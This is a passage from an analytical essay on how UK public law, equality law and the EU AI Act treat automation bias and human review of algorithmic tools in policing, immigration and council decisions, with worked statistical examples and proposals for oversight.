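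Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, suggest that an official who follows a system's prompts without reflection could be making the same error as the housing minister in *Lavender* (1970). That minister refused permission to dig for gravel because the agriculture minister objected, and the court held that he had in effect let his colleague take the decision.

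*Lavender* is also an example of improper delegation, in which the person Parliament chose to make a decision hands it to someone else. Taking advice is lawful provided the adviser doesn't dictate the result. Sales mentions a home secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others, and a custody officer who signs every forecast unread does much the same. A department also can't assume that its power to let officials decide in a minister's name extends to software.

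According to Sales, using an automated system could be lawful if the human can show meaningful oversight of the decision, the authority and competence to change it, and consideration of all the relevant data. European data protection regulators used almost the same words in 2018. An officer who accepts forecasts without reading them would therefore probably fail both the public law test and the data protection test for the same reason.

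The two tests can give different results when a careful officer has to work under a rigid rule. If Durham excluded every suspect with a high forecast from Checkpoint, as Fair Trials reported, an officer could have read the whole file, disagreed with the forecast and still been unable to offer the programme. The force might then have fettered its discretion by allowing no exceptions. A suspect who challenged the policy on that ground wouldn't need to prove how the officer read the forecast.

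Officials can fetter their discretion only where they have some. If the rules for a parking permit leave the clerk no choice, a clerk who follows the software gives up no discretion. The risk is greatest where the decision depends on judgement, such as whether someone is "of good character", which Sales gives as an example of a question AI is currently ill-suited to answer. He thinks it may be unlawful to automate a discretionary decision without oversight by the person who holds the power. On that view, a tool could flag cases for attention but not decide them.

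### Relevant and irrelevant considerations

Public law divides the facts an official might consider into those the official must consider, those the official must ignore, and those the official may consider or ignore. A custody officer who relies only on a forecast may miss something from the first group. Kazim and Tomlinson warn, however, that this ground of review is limited. An official isn't required to consider every fact that a careful person would have found useful.

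Using a tool for the wrong purpose creates the opposite problem. HART was designed to predict reoffending, not attendance at court. If an officer used a high HART forecast to decide that a suspect would miss a hearing next week, a court could treat the forecast as an irrelevant consideration or the officer's inference as an error of fact.

Sales suggests four matters for judges to examine when a tool has influenced a decision:

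- whether each input has an explainable and justifiable link to the decision
- how accurate the system is in live use
- how important the factors outside the algorithm are
- how uncertain the causal relationship is between the inputs and the prediction

For HART, the first item on the list would cover the use of a suspect's postcode, and the third would cover a conviction recorded by another force. The list is demanding for a custody officer, who would need the force to supply most of the answers.

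This ground helps claimants because they don't have to prove what the officer was thinking. If the officer's reasons omit a fact that the law required the officer to consider, it doesn't matter whether automation bias, haste or forgetfulness caused the omission. Proving a pattern of deference is much harder. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a triage system in which every case flagged as high risk ends in an adverse decision. A court would need detailed data to determine whether officials had become dependent on the flags.

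The usual procedure in judicial review makes that even harder. Sales explains that courts rarely hear witnesses, don't ordinarily order disclosure of documents, and rely on the public authority's duty to give a full account of the relevant facts. An authority can be candid and still have no record of how long an officer looked at a file. Sales expects training manuals and design documents to become more important as evidence. But these documents, like the Home Office's manuals for IPIC, can't show how an individual officer worked.

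### The *Tameside* duty to make reasonable inquiries

In 1976 the House of Lords decided a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, but after an election the new councillors decided to keep them. They had little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original one.

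Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. As Huq recounts, the minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. He had not informed himself adequately, and the duty to do so is now called the Tameside duty.

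A breach of this duty is hard to prove. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, the 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. Even if more inquiries would have been sensible, the court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The missing information must also be so central that the decision is irrational without it. In *Balajigari* (2019), an immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

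Most discussion of the duty concerns the facts of the individual case. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an official who relies too heavily on a prompt may breach the duty by not learning enough of those facts. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the authority should also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute it acts under and on how far it relies on the system.

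Homelessness reviews are a good test of this argument. The reviewing officer must actively and independently reconsider the case, according to Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law*, which warns that handing substantive parts of that judgement to AI could hollow out the review. Suppose a council scores applicants' vulnerability with a tool that it developed from the records of families with children but now also uses for single people with mental illness. The officer carefully reads a young man's medical letters, sees a low score and gives it heavy weight.

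This officer has done well on the narrower reading of *Tameside*, because they investigated the applicant's circumstances. But the council may have breached the duty on Huq's reading, because it relied substantially on the score without finding out whether the tool worked for people like this applicant. The officer could not have learned that by reading more about the young man.

It makes little sense to expect each officer to test the software, and the duty to do so belongs to the authority. The council could test the tool once, test it again when it changes the tool or starts using it on new groups, and tell its officers the results. Telling officers matters as much as testing, because Durham's research on HART did not help a custody officer who knew only the misleading 88% figure in the press.

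### Craig's case for stricter review

Paul Craig would go further than Huq. According to Huq's summary of the 2025 edition of Craig's standard textbook, *Administrative Law*, Craig argues that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and doubts whether the usual rationality standard is enough. He suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

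Huq replies that the existing standard is sufficient. If an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the tool's reliability may be central to a rational decision, and deciding without it would then be irrational in the ordinary sense. The authority would have to investigate more, but the court would apply the same threshold for intervening.

The two approaches would give the same answer if the council had never tested its tool on single people, since even a deferential judge might find that irrational. They could differ if the council had run a small test. Suppose it compared the tool's scores with experienced officers' assessments in 40 past cases, found that they agreed in 30, and considered that good enough. Under *Plantagenet Alliance*, the fact that a larger test would have been desirable doesn't establish a breach. But a judge following Craig could decide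 that a test this small was inadequate when the result might leave someone sleeping on the street.

Huq's version is easier for a court to adopt because it requires no new standard of review. But "central" information can still be quite limited, and authorities choose how much to gather. Craig's version would protect claimants better, but judges would have to assess the quality of technical testing, which they are reluctant to do. No court has yet adopted either. In 2023 Kazim and Tomlinson could only argue how public law might apply to automation bias, because the courts had not dealt with it in practice.

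### *Bridges* and the human check

The most important British case on human checks concerns equality law. South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017, and Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged it. Among other things, he argued that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never properly considered whether its software was more likely to misidentify women or people from ethnic minorities. That duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality.

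The first court to hear the case rejected the argument. It was impressed by what it called a failsafe, that no officer approached anyone until a human operator had reviewed the match and agreed with it. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that at least two people, including a police officer, had to decide to act on a match, but held that this was not enough to discharge the duty. It gave three reasons.

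The duty concerns the process an authority follows before and while it adopts a policy, so a human check on the eventual result can't replace it. Humans also make mistakes, especially in identifying strangers, which is why judges give juries special warnings about identification evidence. The later trials in London support this point, since officers there stopped 14 people whom the software had wrongly matched. The check also did not address the complaint that the force had obtained no information about possible bias in the software.

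The force's evidence of fairness came from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts and saw no bias. Of these alerts, 208 were wrong, and 98.5% of those involved people he classed as white north European. The judges replied that he knew only who had triggered an alert, not who had walked past the cameras, because the system immediately deleted almost everyone else's data.

The missing figure mattered because the same alerts are consistent with serious bias against either group, depending on how many of the people who passed the cameras were white. The officer's percentages amount to about 205 wrong alerts for white people and three for everyone else. Suppose 100,000 people had passed the cameras. If only 500 of them were not white, 0.6% of that group would have triggered a wrong alert, roughly three times the rate for white people. If 10,000 were not white, their rate would have been 0.03%,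 about an eighth of the rate for white people.

The manufacturer had kept the details of its training data confidential, and a witness from the company assured the court that the data included a wide range of ethnicities and roughly equal numbers of men and women. The Court of Appeal accepted that commercial secrecy might be understandable, but the force couldn't delegate its duty and had to satisfy itself about bias, directly or through independent verification. The force acted unlawfully because it hadn't done everything reasonable to find out whether the software was biased, though the court made no finding that it was.

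Under this reasoning, a force could breach section 149 by buying software without investigating its biases, even if excellent operators were meaningfully involved in every decision. The duty is also continuing, so a force that sees its officers overriding a tool more often for one ethnic group should probably look into it, although *Bridges* concerned the software and the judges did not consider overrides.

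A claimant who wins on this ground may get only a limited remedy. In *Bridges*, the parties agreed that the only remedy required was a declaration of what the force had done wrong. The duty concerns process, so a force that investigates thoroughly and considers its findings can then decide how much weight to give them.

### The 2026 challenge to the Metropolitan Police

On 21 April 2026, the High Court decided another case on police facial recognition, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*. In February 2024, the Met's software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Carlo, the other claimant, runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

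The court didn't decide whether the officers had handled Thompson's match properly, although his experience looks like an ideal test of a human check, because an officer has to decide whether the man matches the photograph. The claim challenged only the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, seven months after the stop, and argued that it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The judges disagreed and dismissed the claim. The policy limits deployments to three defined purposes, sets criteria for the watchlists and requires senior authorisation.

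The claimants did not rely on the public sector equality duty. They raised concerns about disproportionate effects on ethnic minorities, but the evidence presented did not persuade the judges that these made the policy unlawful. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a commentary by a barrister from the same chambers as two of the Met's lawyers, predicts that discrimination will be a promising basis for future claims with proper evidence. It also describes the case as the courts' first discussion of AI in public decision-making for more than five years. The reasoning in *Bridges* about human checks therefore stands, and nobody has yet tested it on a custody or visa decision.

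### Whether an officer must consult or follow a tool

The cases and principles so far mainly concern an officer who trusts software too much. But a custody officer might also send a suspect towards prosecution without reading the software's moderate forecast.

UK law appears to impose no general duty to consult a decision-support tool, let alone to follow one. Parliament could create a duty to consult, as Kentucky did when it required judges to consider a risk assessment. Without such a statute, a forecast will usually be something an official may take into account or leave out. Ignoring it is unlawful only if no reasonable officer would have done so. That would have been difficult to show in Durham, where the officers' own forecasts were nearly as accurate as HART's. The argument would be stronger if a tool was right far more often than the officers, or if it supplied the only systematic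 assessment of a serious danger.

An organisation can create a duty through its own policy. Sales cites Supreme Court authority that, in certain circumstances, a person has a right to have their application decided under the policy a public body has adopted. If a force's policy requires officers to consult the forecast before deciding on diversion, a suspect could complain that the officer in their case had not. That right would not entitle the suspect to diversion, because an officer who read the forecast and disagreed with it would have complied with the policy.

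A policy that required officers always to accept a recommendation would conflict with the rule against fettering discretion, so any lawful policy has to leave room for overrides. Sales thinks that automated systems can promote consistency, but that there will also be legitimate reasons not to adopt the outcome a system proposes. As a matter of fairness, someone who stands to benefit from a policy may be entitled to make representations before the authority departs from it.

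### Inconsistency without an explanation

Suppose one officer diverts a first-time shoplifter with a moderate-risk forecast, and a colleague prosecutes another with the same forecast and a similar record. The difference in treatment is not in itself a ground for judicial review. The Supreme Court has described equal treatment as generally desirable but declined to make it a free-standing principle of administrative law. The second suspect would have to show that the difference was irrational or that the second officer had broken a policy.

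When an officer gives no reasons, it is hard to show that they followed or rejected advice without thought. Public bodies have no general duty to explain their decisions, though a statute or fairness may require it. Courts are wary of letting an authority add new reasons later if it had to give them at the time, but Sales notes that judges have been willing to consider explanations in later correspondence where there was no such duty. By then, an officer who never looked at the forecast may be able to find a defensible reason in the file.

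How useful *Tameside* is against a rejection depends on what else the officer considered. If the officer ignored the forecast but read the file and checked the national records, the inquiry was probably adequate, since custody officers made the same decisions for decades without forecasts. If the officer read nothing and acted on instinct, the duty of inquiry is much more likely to apply. The fault is then the lack of any inquiry, and the rejected forecast is only part of the evidence for it.

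The law is thus stricter about unthinking acceptance than unthinking rejection. Parliament gave the decision to a person, and an officer who decides alone is at least the person it chose. However, a cautious public body could reduce its legal risk by tolerating officers who ignore a good tool, even though their mistakes would affect suspects just as seriously as the tool's.

### Equal recommendations and unequal overrides

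Discrimination law is the strongest constraint on rejecting advice. Kazim and Tomlinson report Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that judges were more likely to override the algorithm to impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white defendants. Judges' use of discretion could therefore produce unequal results even when the recommendation was apparently neutral.

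Suppose a tool recommends diversion for 100 people in each of two ethnic groups, and officers override 5 recommendations in one group and 20 in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for diversion | 100 | 100 |
| Overridden and prosecuted | 5 | 20 |
| Diverted | 95 | 80 |

The tool treated these two groups identically, but members of group B were four times as likely to face prosecution. The force's defenders could reply that group B's chance of diversion was only about 16% lower. Both figures are correct, and the parties might first argue in court about which one matters.

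The outcome can be unequal even if the score is fair in a stronger sense. Suppose diversion was unsuitable for five people in each group, so that correct overrides would have removed five from each. All five overrides in group A could have been right, but at least 15 of the 20 in group B were mistakes. Testing the software for bias, as *Bridges* requires, would not have revealed these mistakes, because officers made them after the software had produced its scores.

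Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap this large would occur only about once in 450 times if officers were equally likely to override in both groups. But sample size matters a lot. With 20 people in each group, and one override in one group and four in the other, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three. A small force might need several years of decisions to distinguish a real difference from chance.

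The gap could also reflect real differences between the cases. Officers might have found recent threats of violence, which the tool didn't include, in more of group B's files. Or they might have judged similar facts more harshly when the suspect belonged to group B.

Such a gap could arise even if no officer treated the groups differently. Suppose the force has two custody suites. Officers in the first accept every recommendation, while officers in the second override a quarter of them, whoever the suspect is. If 80 people in group A go through the first suite and 20 through the second, officers override five recommendations. If the proportions are reversed for group B, they override 20, and the whole gap comes from uneven use of the tool. Albright found a similar effect in Kentucky, where judges in whiter counties were more receptive to the new system than judges in counties with more black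 residents. Individual judges there also treated similar defendants differently by race, so both causes contributed.

### What a claimant would have to prove

The legal claim depends on the cause. For direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, a man in group B would have to show that officers treated him less favourably because of his race than they treated, or would have treated, someone in materially similar circumstances. He doesn't need an admission from the officers, because if he proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the force has to disprove it. The figures of 5 and 20 would help him, but a court would probably also want to see files from group A that resembled his own and ended in diversion.

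A claim about the two custody suites would fit indirect discrimination better, because each suite treated everyone alike. He would need to identify a provision, criterion or practice that the force applied to everyone, such as letting each suite decide how to use the tool. He would then have to show that it put members of group B, including him, at a particular disadvantage. The force could defend the practice as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Local discretion can be a legitimate aim, but a force that had never compared its suites would struggle to explain why one overrode a quarter of the recommendations and the other none.

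In a claim under section 149, the man would have to prove only that the force had failed to consider the risk properly, not that anyone had discriminated. Winning might lead to a declaration and a review of the policy while his own prosecution went ahead.

He would first have to know that the tool had recommended diversion. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people are often unaware that AI is being used in a way that affects them. In this example the officers may have been meaningfully involved, in which case the duty to tell him about an automated decision would not apply. He would see the decision to prosecute but have no reason to suspect that a tool had recommended diversion.

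He would also need figures for other people. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that such claims depend on the government having collected detailed enough data and published it, none of which can be taken for granted. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether claimants can challenge a public body for failing to collect information, and considers the *Tameside* duty and the public sector equality duty as possible routes. Either would be an indirect way to get evidence that a force could have recorded from the start. If its records show only who was prosecuted and who was diverted, nobody can tell the 25 people whose recommendations for diversion were overridden by officers from suspects the tool never recommended for diversion.

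## Measures to make review meaningful and evidence that they work

Public bodies can take several measures to make officers examine a tool's advice more carefully, and some would also produce the records that courts and auditors now lack. Evidence that these measures work is limited. Ben Green reviews much of it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Most of the experiments he cites tested volunteers or professionals in other fields, so the results may not apply to custody officers or visa caseworkers.

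### The officer's own view before the advice

The measure with the best support is to have the officer read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the tool's advice. This targets automation bias because the officer forms an opinion before there is any advice to accept. Green reports that asking for a preliminary decision can improve how people use an algorithm. One of the two studies he cites is his larger experiment with Chen, in which participants gave their own estimates first in one version of the task. But even in that version, they were not good judges of the model's accuracy.

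Provisional decisions also show whether the advice changed the officer's decision. Suppose an officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and would get 70 right alone, while the tool gets 75. They disagree in 35 cases, and the tool is right in 20 of those.

| What the officer does in the 35 disagreements | Final decisions that are right | Final decisions that match the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes the provisional decision | 70 | 65 |
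| Always changes it | 75 | 100 |
| Changes 20, chosen at random | About 73 | 85 |
| Changes 20, and is right to do so in 16 | 82 | 85 |

The officers in the last two rows agree with the tool equally often. Without the provisional decisions, an auditor couldn't tell that the tool had no influence on 65 of the 85 matches, or find the 20 that it did influence.

The main drawback is the time it takes, and officers may skip the step, as Durham's did in about a fifth of cases. Officers may also reject the tool's output more reflexively, because those who have already written down an opinion may defend it.

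The officer's view may also become less independent over time. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish judgements that a person could have reached alone from those that depend on how the system frames the problem. Their example is a clinician whose idea of a dangerous patient has changed through long use of a warning system. Similarly, a custody officer who had seen thousands of HART forecasts might record a "provisional" forecast that reproduced HART's patterns, which would make agreement between the two less reassuring. Baum and Laux suggest alerting people when their judgement differs from an independent benchmark, which could come from a colleague who doesn't use the tool.

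### Reasons for acceptance as well as rejection

The Home Office's manuals for IPIC reportedly required caseworkers to give reasons only when they rejected the tool's advice, which would make accepting it quicker. Requiring reasons for both choices removes that incentive. The measure is aimed at automation bias, but it might also discourage reflexive rejection, because officers would have to give a better reason than a general dislike of algorithmic tools.

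Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk-scoring tool in child welfare and, according to Green, requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. He lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. The rule covers only overrides, so even a favourable evaluation wouldn't show what happens when staff have to justify agreeing with the tool.

A caseworker who handles 60 recommendations a day would spend five hours explaining every decision, at five minutes each. An agency could instead ask for reasons for every rejection and a random tenth of acceptances. If the caseworker rejected 12 recommendations and accepted 48, this would take about 85 minutes, compared with an hour for explaining only the rejections.

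Written reasons may also be sincere but wrong. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no point in using a score that can't change any decision. He also cites evidence that people often don't notice when an algorithm has influenced them, so an officer could honestly write "I reached this view independently" and be mistaken. A reason that names a document or a fact is more useful, because someone else can check it.

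According to LOTI's guidance, London councils probably already have a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions, including how a human considered an algorithmic tool's recommendation. That goes further than Lord Sales, who found no general duty on public bodies to explain their decisions.

### Error rates and uncertainty on the screen

A tool could show how often similar forecasts have been correct, or how close the model's vote was on the current one. For example, a custody officer using HART might have seen that a serious offence followed 34% of high-risk forecasts, or that the model had classed a suspect as low risk by two votes out of 509.

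This information could correct both too much and too little trust in high forecasts. An officer who had read the press figure of 88% would trust a high forecast less. An officer inclined to dismiss high forecasts because two-thirds of them were wrong would learn that a serious offence was still about 15 times as likely after a high forecast as after a low one.

Tests of similar measures are discouraging. In studies that Green cites, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions. They sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations, even when they had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Another study found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors. An error rate is a different kind of information from an explanation, so showing one might still help, but these results are a good reason to test a display before officers use it.

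The Wisconsin court also required a list of known concerns to accompany COMPAS scores. Green thinks this left judges with conflicting guidance, because the court praised such tools as reliable while warning that they could be wrong. A general warning doesn't identify the wrong scores. Error rates for each class of forecast are more specific, but an officer who knows how often high forecasts are wrong still doesn't know whether a particular one is.

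Producing accuracy figures takes far more work than displaying them. Durham had to follow suspects for two years to measure its model's accuracy, and would have had to do so again after changing the model.

### Training

Training targets officers who don't understand a tool's limits. According to research that Green cites, training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify a system's output. In the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials, officers likewise tended to act on alerts despite clear briefings.

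Training is probably more useful for conveying specific facts than for changing habits. An officer who learns that HART has no records from other forces knows which database to check, which they wouldn't know from learning only that automation bias exists.

A course that focuses on a tool's failures could also lead officers to reject good advice. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that measures against automation bias can make people give a system's output too little weight, which harms the people whose cases they decide.

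LOTI's guidance suggests that organisations have an active duty to train human reviewers and to assess the quality of their work, though the assessment is easier to neglect. PoliceAI, a centre within the College of Policing, now runs a national police course on generative AI, which is a sensible subject for training after the errors in the West Midlands. The College's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* also announced a Copilot Centre of Excellence for autumn 2026, to share prompts and lessons between forces. To find out whether the training works, PoliceAI would have to compare how often trained and untrained staff catch false statements, because attendance records only show who took the course.

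### Test cases with known wrong advice

An agency could measure over-reliance on an algorithmic tool directly by adding test files with known answers to a caseworker's queue. Some of the files must contain correct advice from the tool, or a caseworker who rejected all of its advice would get a perfect score.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing a particular oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators would require it for every high-risk system because of the cost. The results for one person would also be imprecise. If a caseworker accepts wrong advice in 12 of 20 test files, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be between about 36% and 81%. If ten caseworkers each reviewed 20 files and had the same combined rate, the range would narrow to between about 53% and 67%, so the method is better for judging a team or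 a procedure than for disciplining an individual.

Test files suit paper decisions about visas or benefits. They are harder to use in police custody, where the suspect is there in person, so a force would have to use a simulation, and officers who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful than usual. Test files might also keep caseworkers alert, because caseworkers would see wrong advice more often than they would from a good tool alone. Nobody seems to have tried this with custody officers or visa caseworkers.

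### Audits by officer and by group

An audit compares how different officers respond to the same advice and how each officer treats different groups. It is meant to detect inconsistency between officers and selective adherence to the advice, neither of which is visible in a single case file.

Audits of this kind have found both good and bad overrides. Green cites American studies in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and were harsher towards Black defendants, as in Kentucky. An evaluation in Allegheny County found that staff had overridden many of an algorithmic tool's errors. These studies show that an audit can detect a problem, but they provide no evidence that officers change their behaviour when they see the results.

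Small numbers limit what a force can learn about one officer from an audit. If an officer overrides 20 of 200 recommendations, the measured rate is 10%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be between 6% and 15%. If a force tests 100 officers who all behave alike and uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five will look unusual by chance. A sensible force would treat an unusual rate as a reason to read that officer's files.

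### UK frameworks and their legal force

Most UK guidance on these tools isn't binding. The ALGO-CARE checklist, which Oswald and colleagues proposed in their study of HART, has no legal force of its own. It lists questions for police forces under eight headings: advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. One question is whether the force can justify the tool's rate of false positives, which would have been difficult to answer for HART. Oswald and colleagues also thought that some decisions, such as those affecting the right to life, might need to be free of algorithmic influence.

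In 2018 RUSI called for a process to resolve disagreements between officers and algorithms, one of 11 recommendations in a report it produced with the University of Winchester. RUSI wanted the College of Policing to include the process in national guidance and the police inspectorate to check that forces followed it. A force might, for instance, send disputed cases to a second officer who had seen neither the forecast nor the first officer's view. This would help when officers reject an algorithm's advice, but it would not apply to officers who always accept it.

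The College of Policing's *Data ethics principles* (2025) require a human to make the final decision where it could affect people, but don't explain how that person should review the advice. The College's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) adds that the person should be aware of the technology's risks and limitations.

The College of Policing's principles are part of its authorised professional practice, which is the official source of guidance on police work but isn't legislation. Forces have some discretion over how closely they follow its guidance on data-driven technologies. According to the College's *Introduction* (2025) to that guidance, this choice should depend on the technology's potential impact and risk. Privacy International told the College during its consultation that the guidance would not necessarily lead officers to a lawful decision about deployment.

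In January 2026, LOTI published guidance for councils written by the law firm Shoosmiths. It is not binding, does not cover police work and describes the law as it stood on 1 January, before Article 22A took effect. Shoosmiths also summarises the government's *AI Playbook*, a voluntary guide that advises civil servants to be cautious about fully automating significant decisions.

The London guidance identifies one binding right that applies even when a human was meaningfully involved. Under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, people can object when a public body uses their data to carry out a public task. The council must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds, and Shoosmiths argues that in practice somebody has to review the matter to decide whether such grounds exist. That review may cover only the council's general practice, so the person's own case might still not be reviewed.

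### Proof before deployment

Green doubts that better training or design can fully solve the problem. Governments adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes, even though, in his view, judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

He also thinks that human oversight shifts blame onto frontline staff. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

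Green therefore proposes two stages of institutional oversight. First, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm in a written report, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. Second, the public would review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how far it could be trusted and how much discretion the decision required.

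| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only a human, with the algorithm's help where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only a human |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only a human, with the algorithm's help where rigorous research shows a benefit |

A decision about a parking permit probably belongs on the left of the table, and a decision to prosecute on the right. Under this scheme, Durham Constabulary would have had to show that officers made better decisions with HART's forecasts than without them before it could use the tool. The force's published comparison of officers with the model did not test this.

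National police guidance already covers part of Green's first stage. Under the College of Policing's *Data-driven technologies* guidance, forces should show before full deployment that a tool is accurate and that it either outperforms existing methods or provides a new capability. They should also collect and publish data on the tool's effects on equality and human rights. But the guidance includes no specific test of whether officers can catch the tool's mistakes.

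There is no equivalent of Green's public approval either. The College of Policing's *Governance* guidance describes independent scrutiny as vital but advisory, and leaves the decision to the chief constable. According to the Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*, chief officers have paid for most police AI from their own core budgets, so a small force might struggle to fund rigorous tests. PoliceAI could run such tests once for all forces. It has £75 million over three years to develop, pilot and roll out tools across England and Wales, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026).

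### The case for individual review

An agency that approves a tool can know its error rate without knowing which cases it will get wrong, so someone still has to look at each suspect's case. A police officer may have information that the model lacks. Oswald and colleagues expected that custody officers would often have information from local knowledge or other databases that outweighed the forecast, but they did not measure this.

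However, it reveals a gap in Green's evidence, because the volunteers in his experiments had no such information. Suppose 5% of files contain a decisive fact that is not in the tool's data. A reviewer who found those facts and left every other recommendation alone would improve the results, even if they were bad at forecasting. Looking for missing facts is a narrower task than judging whether a forecast is right. The overrides in Allegheny County also suggest that staff can sometimes correct a tool.

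Green could answer that people give too much weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, so they may not look for the missing fact, or may undervalue it if they find it. He also cites evidence that a tool's errors make expert judgements worse. Which effect is stronger probably varies between tools and workplaces, which supports his demand for testing before deployment.

The philosopher Reuben Binns, whom Green cites, offers another argument for individual review: individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual questions. On this view, someone should consider a suspect's particular circumstances even if a rule would produce fewer errors overall. Green accepts that such decisions need human discretion, and his scheme doesn't abolish individual review. He objects to governments using that review to justify a tool they couldn't otherwise defend.

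The harder disagreement is over when evidence is needed. Oswald and colleagues would let police use unproven algorithms in controlled trials for a limited period, because only real use shows how a tool performs. Green wants the evidence before police use a tool. Durham's forecasts, which were hidden from officers, offer a partial compromise because the force could measure their accuracy without influencing any decision. But testing officers' oversight requires showing them the advice, so the force would need realistic simulations or a small trial that affected real suspects.

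Baum and Laux propose combining the two kinds of oversight. When the officer who makes the decision is also the only person available to check the tool, they suggest that someone independent monitor patterns across many cases while others check compliance with the law.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias.

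The duty falls on the provider, but the provider doesn't control many of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen, while the public body using the software determines the workload, the staffing and much of the training. Article 26 requires that body to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that both organisations have to address the bias.

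Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. An officer can know about automation bias and still be subject to it, and a single decision rarely shows what influenced it. An investigator would need to examine several decisions and know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. An expert might use time stamps to look for lapses in attention, or examine what the provider told reviewers about the bias.

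Article 14 also names automation bias, but the Act doesn't mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers might therefore encourage reviewers to reject too many recommendations. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would show no automation bias but would be a poor overseer.

The Act has a more concrete rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. According to LOTI's guidance, two competent people must independently confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. In the London trials, one person's decision was enough. However, the Act allows EU or national law to set the two-person rule aside for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

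Complying with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act wouldn't settle whether a decision was automated under the EU's GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a score could still decisively shape the result, as in the SCHUFA case, even if the reviewer knew about automation bias. Baum and Laux describe the difference between the two laws as one between presence and effectiveness. As worded, Article 22 of the EU's GDPR concerns whether a human took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 concerns whether oversight was effective. The UK's requirement of "meaningful" involvement falls somewhere between the two.

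The duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as policing, asylum and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. LOTI's guidance gives August 2026 because it predates the change. The Act is unlikely to bind British councils in any case, although Shoosmiths expects it to influence the design of systems sold in the UK.

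### Proposals for reform in the UK

The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, may propose a legal framework specifically for automated decision-making in the public sector. Its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on the subject. Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to review public sector use of AI in automated decisions* reports that the Commission called such a framework "the most significant current challenge in public law". Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports that the Commission also considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising these decisions.

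The Commission defines these decisions as those made "by or for public bodies" using algorithms and AI, which could include decisions that an officer signs. Its research was at a very early stage in September 2025. Beatrice Wood of the law firm Sharpe Pritchard suggested in Local Government Lawyer at the time that the Commission might consider new transparency duties, limits on data and uses, and looser rules on who can challenge a faulty system. Looser rules on challenges could matter for biased overrides, because the pattern appears only across many cases and a single claimant may be unable to prove it.

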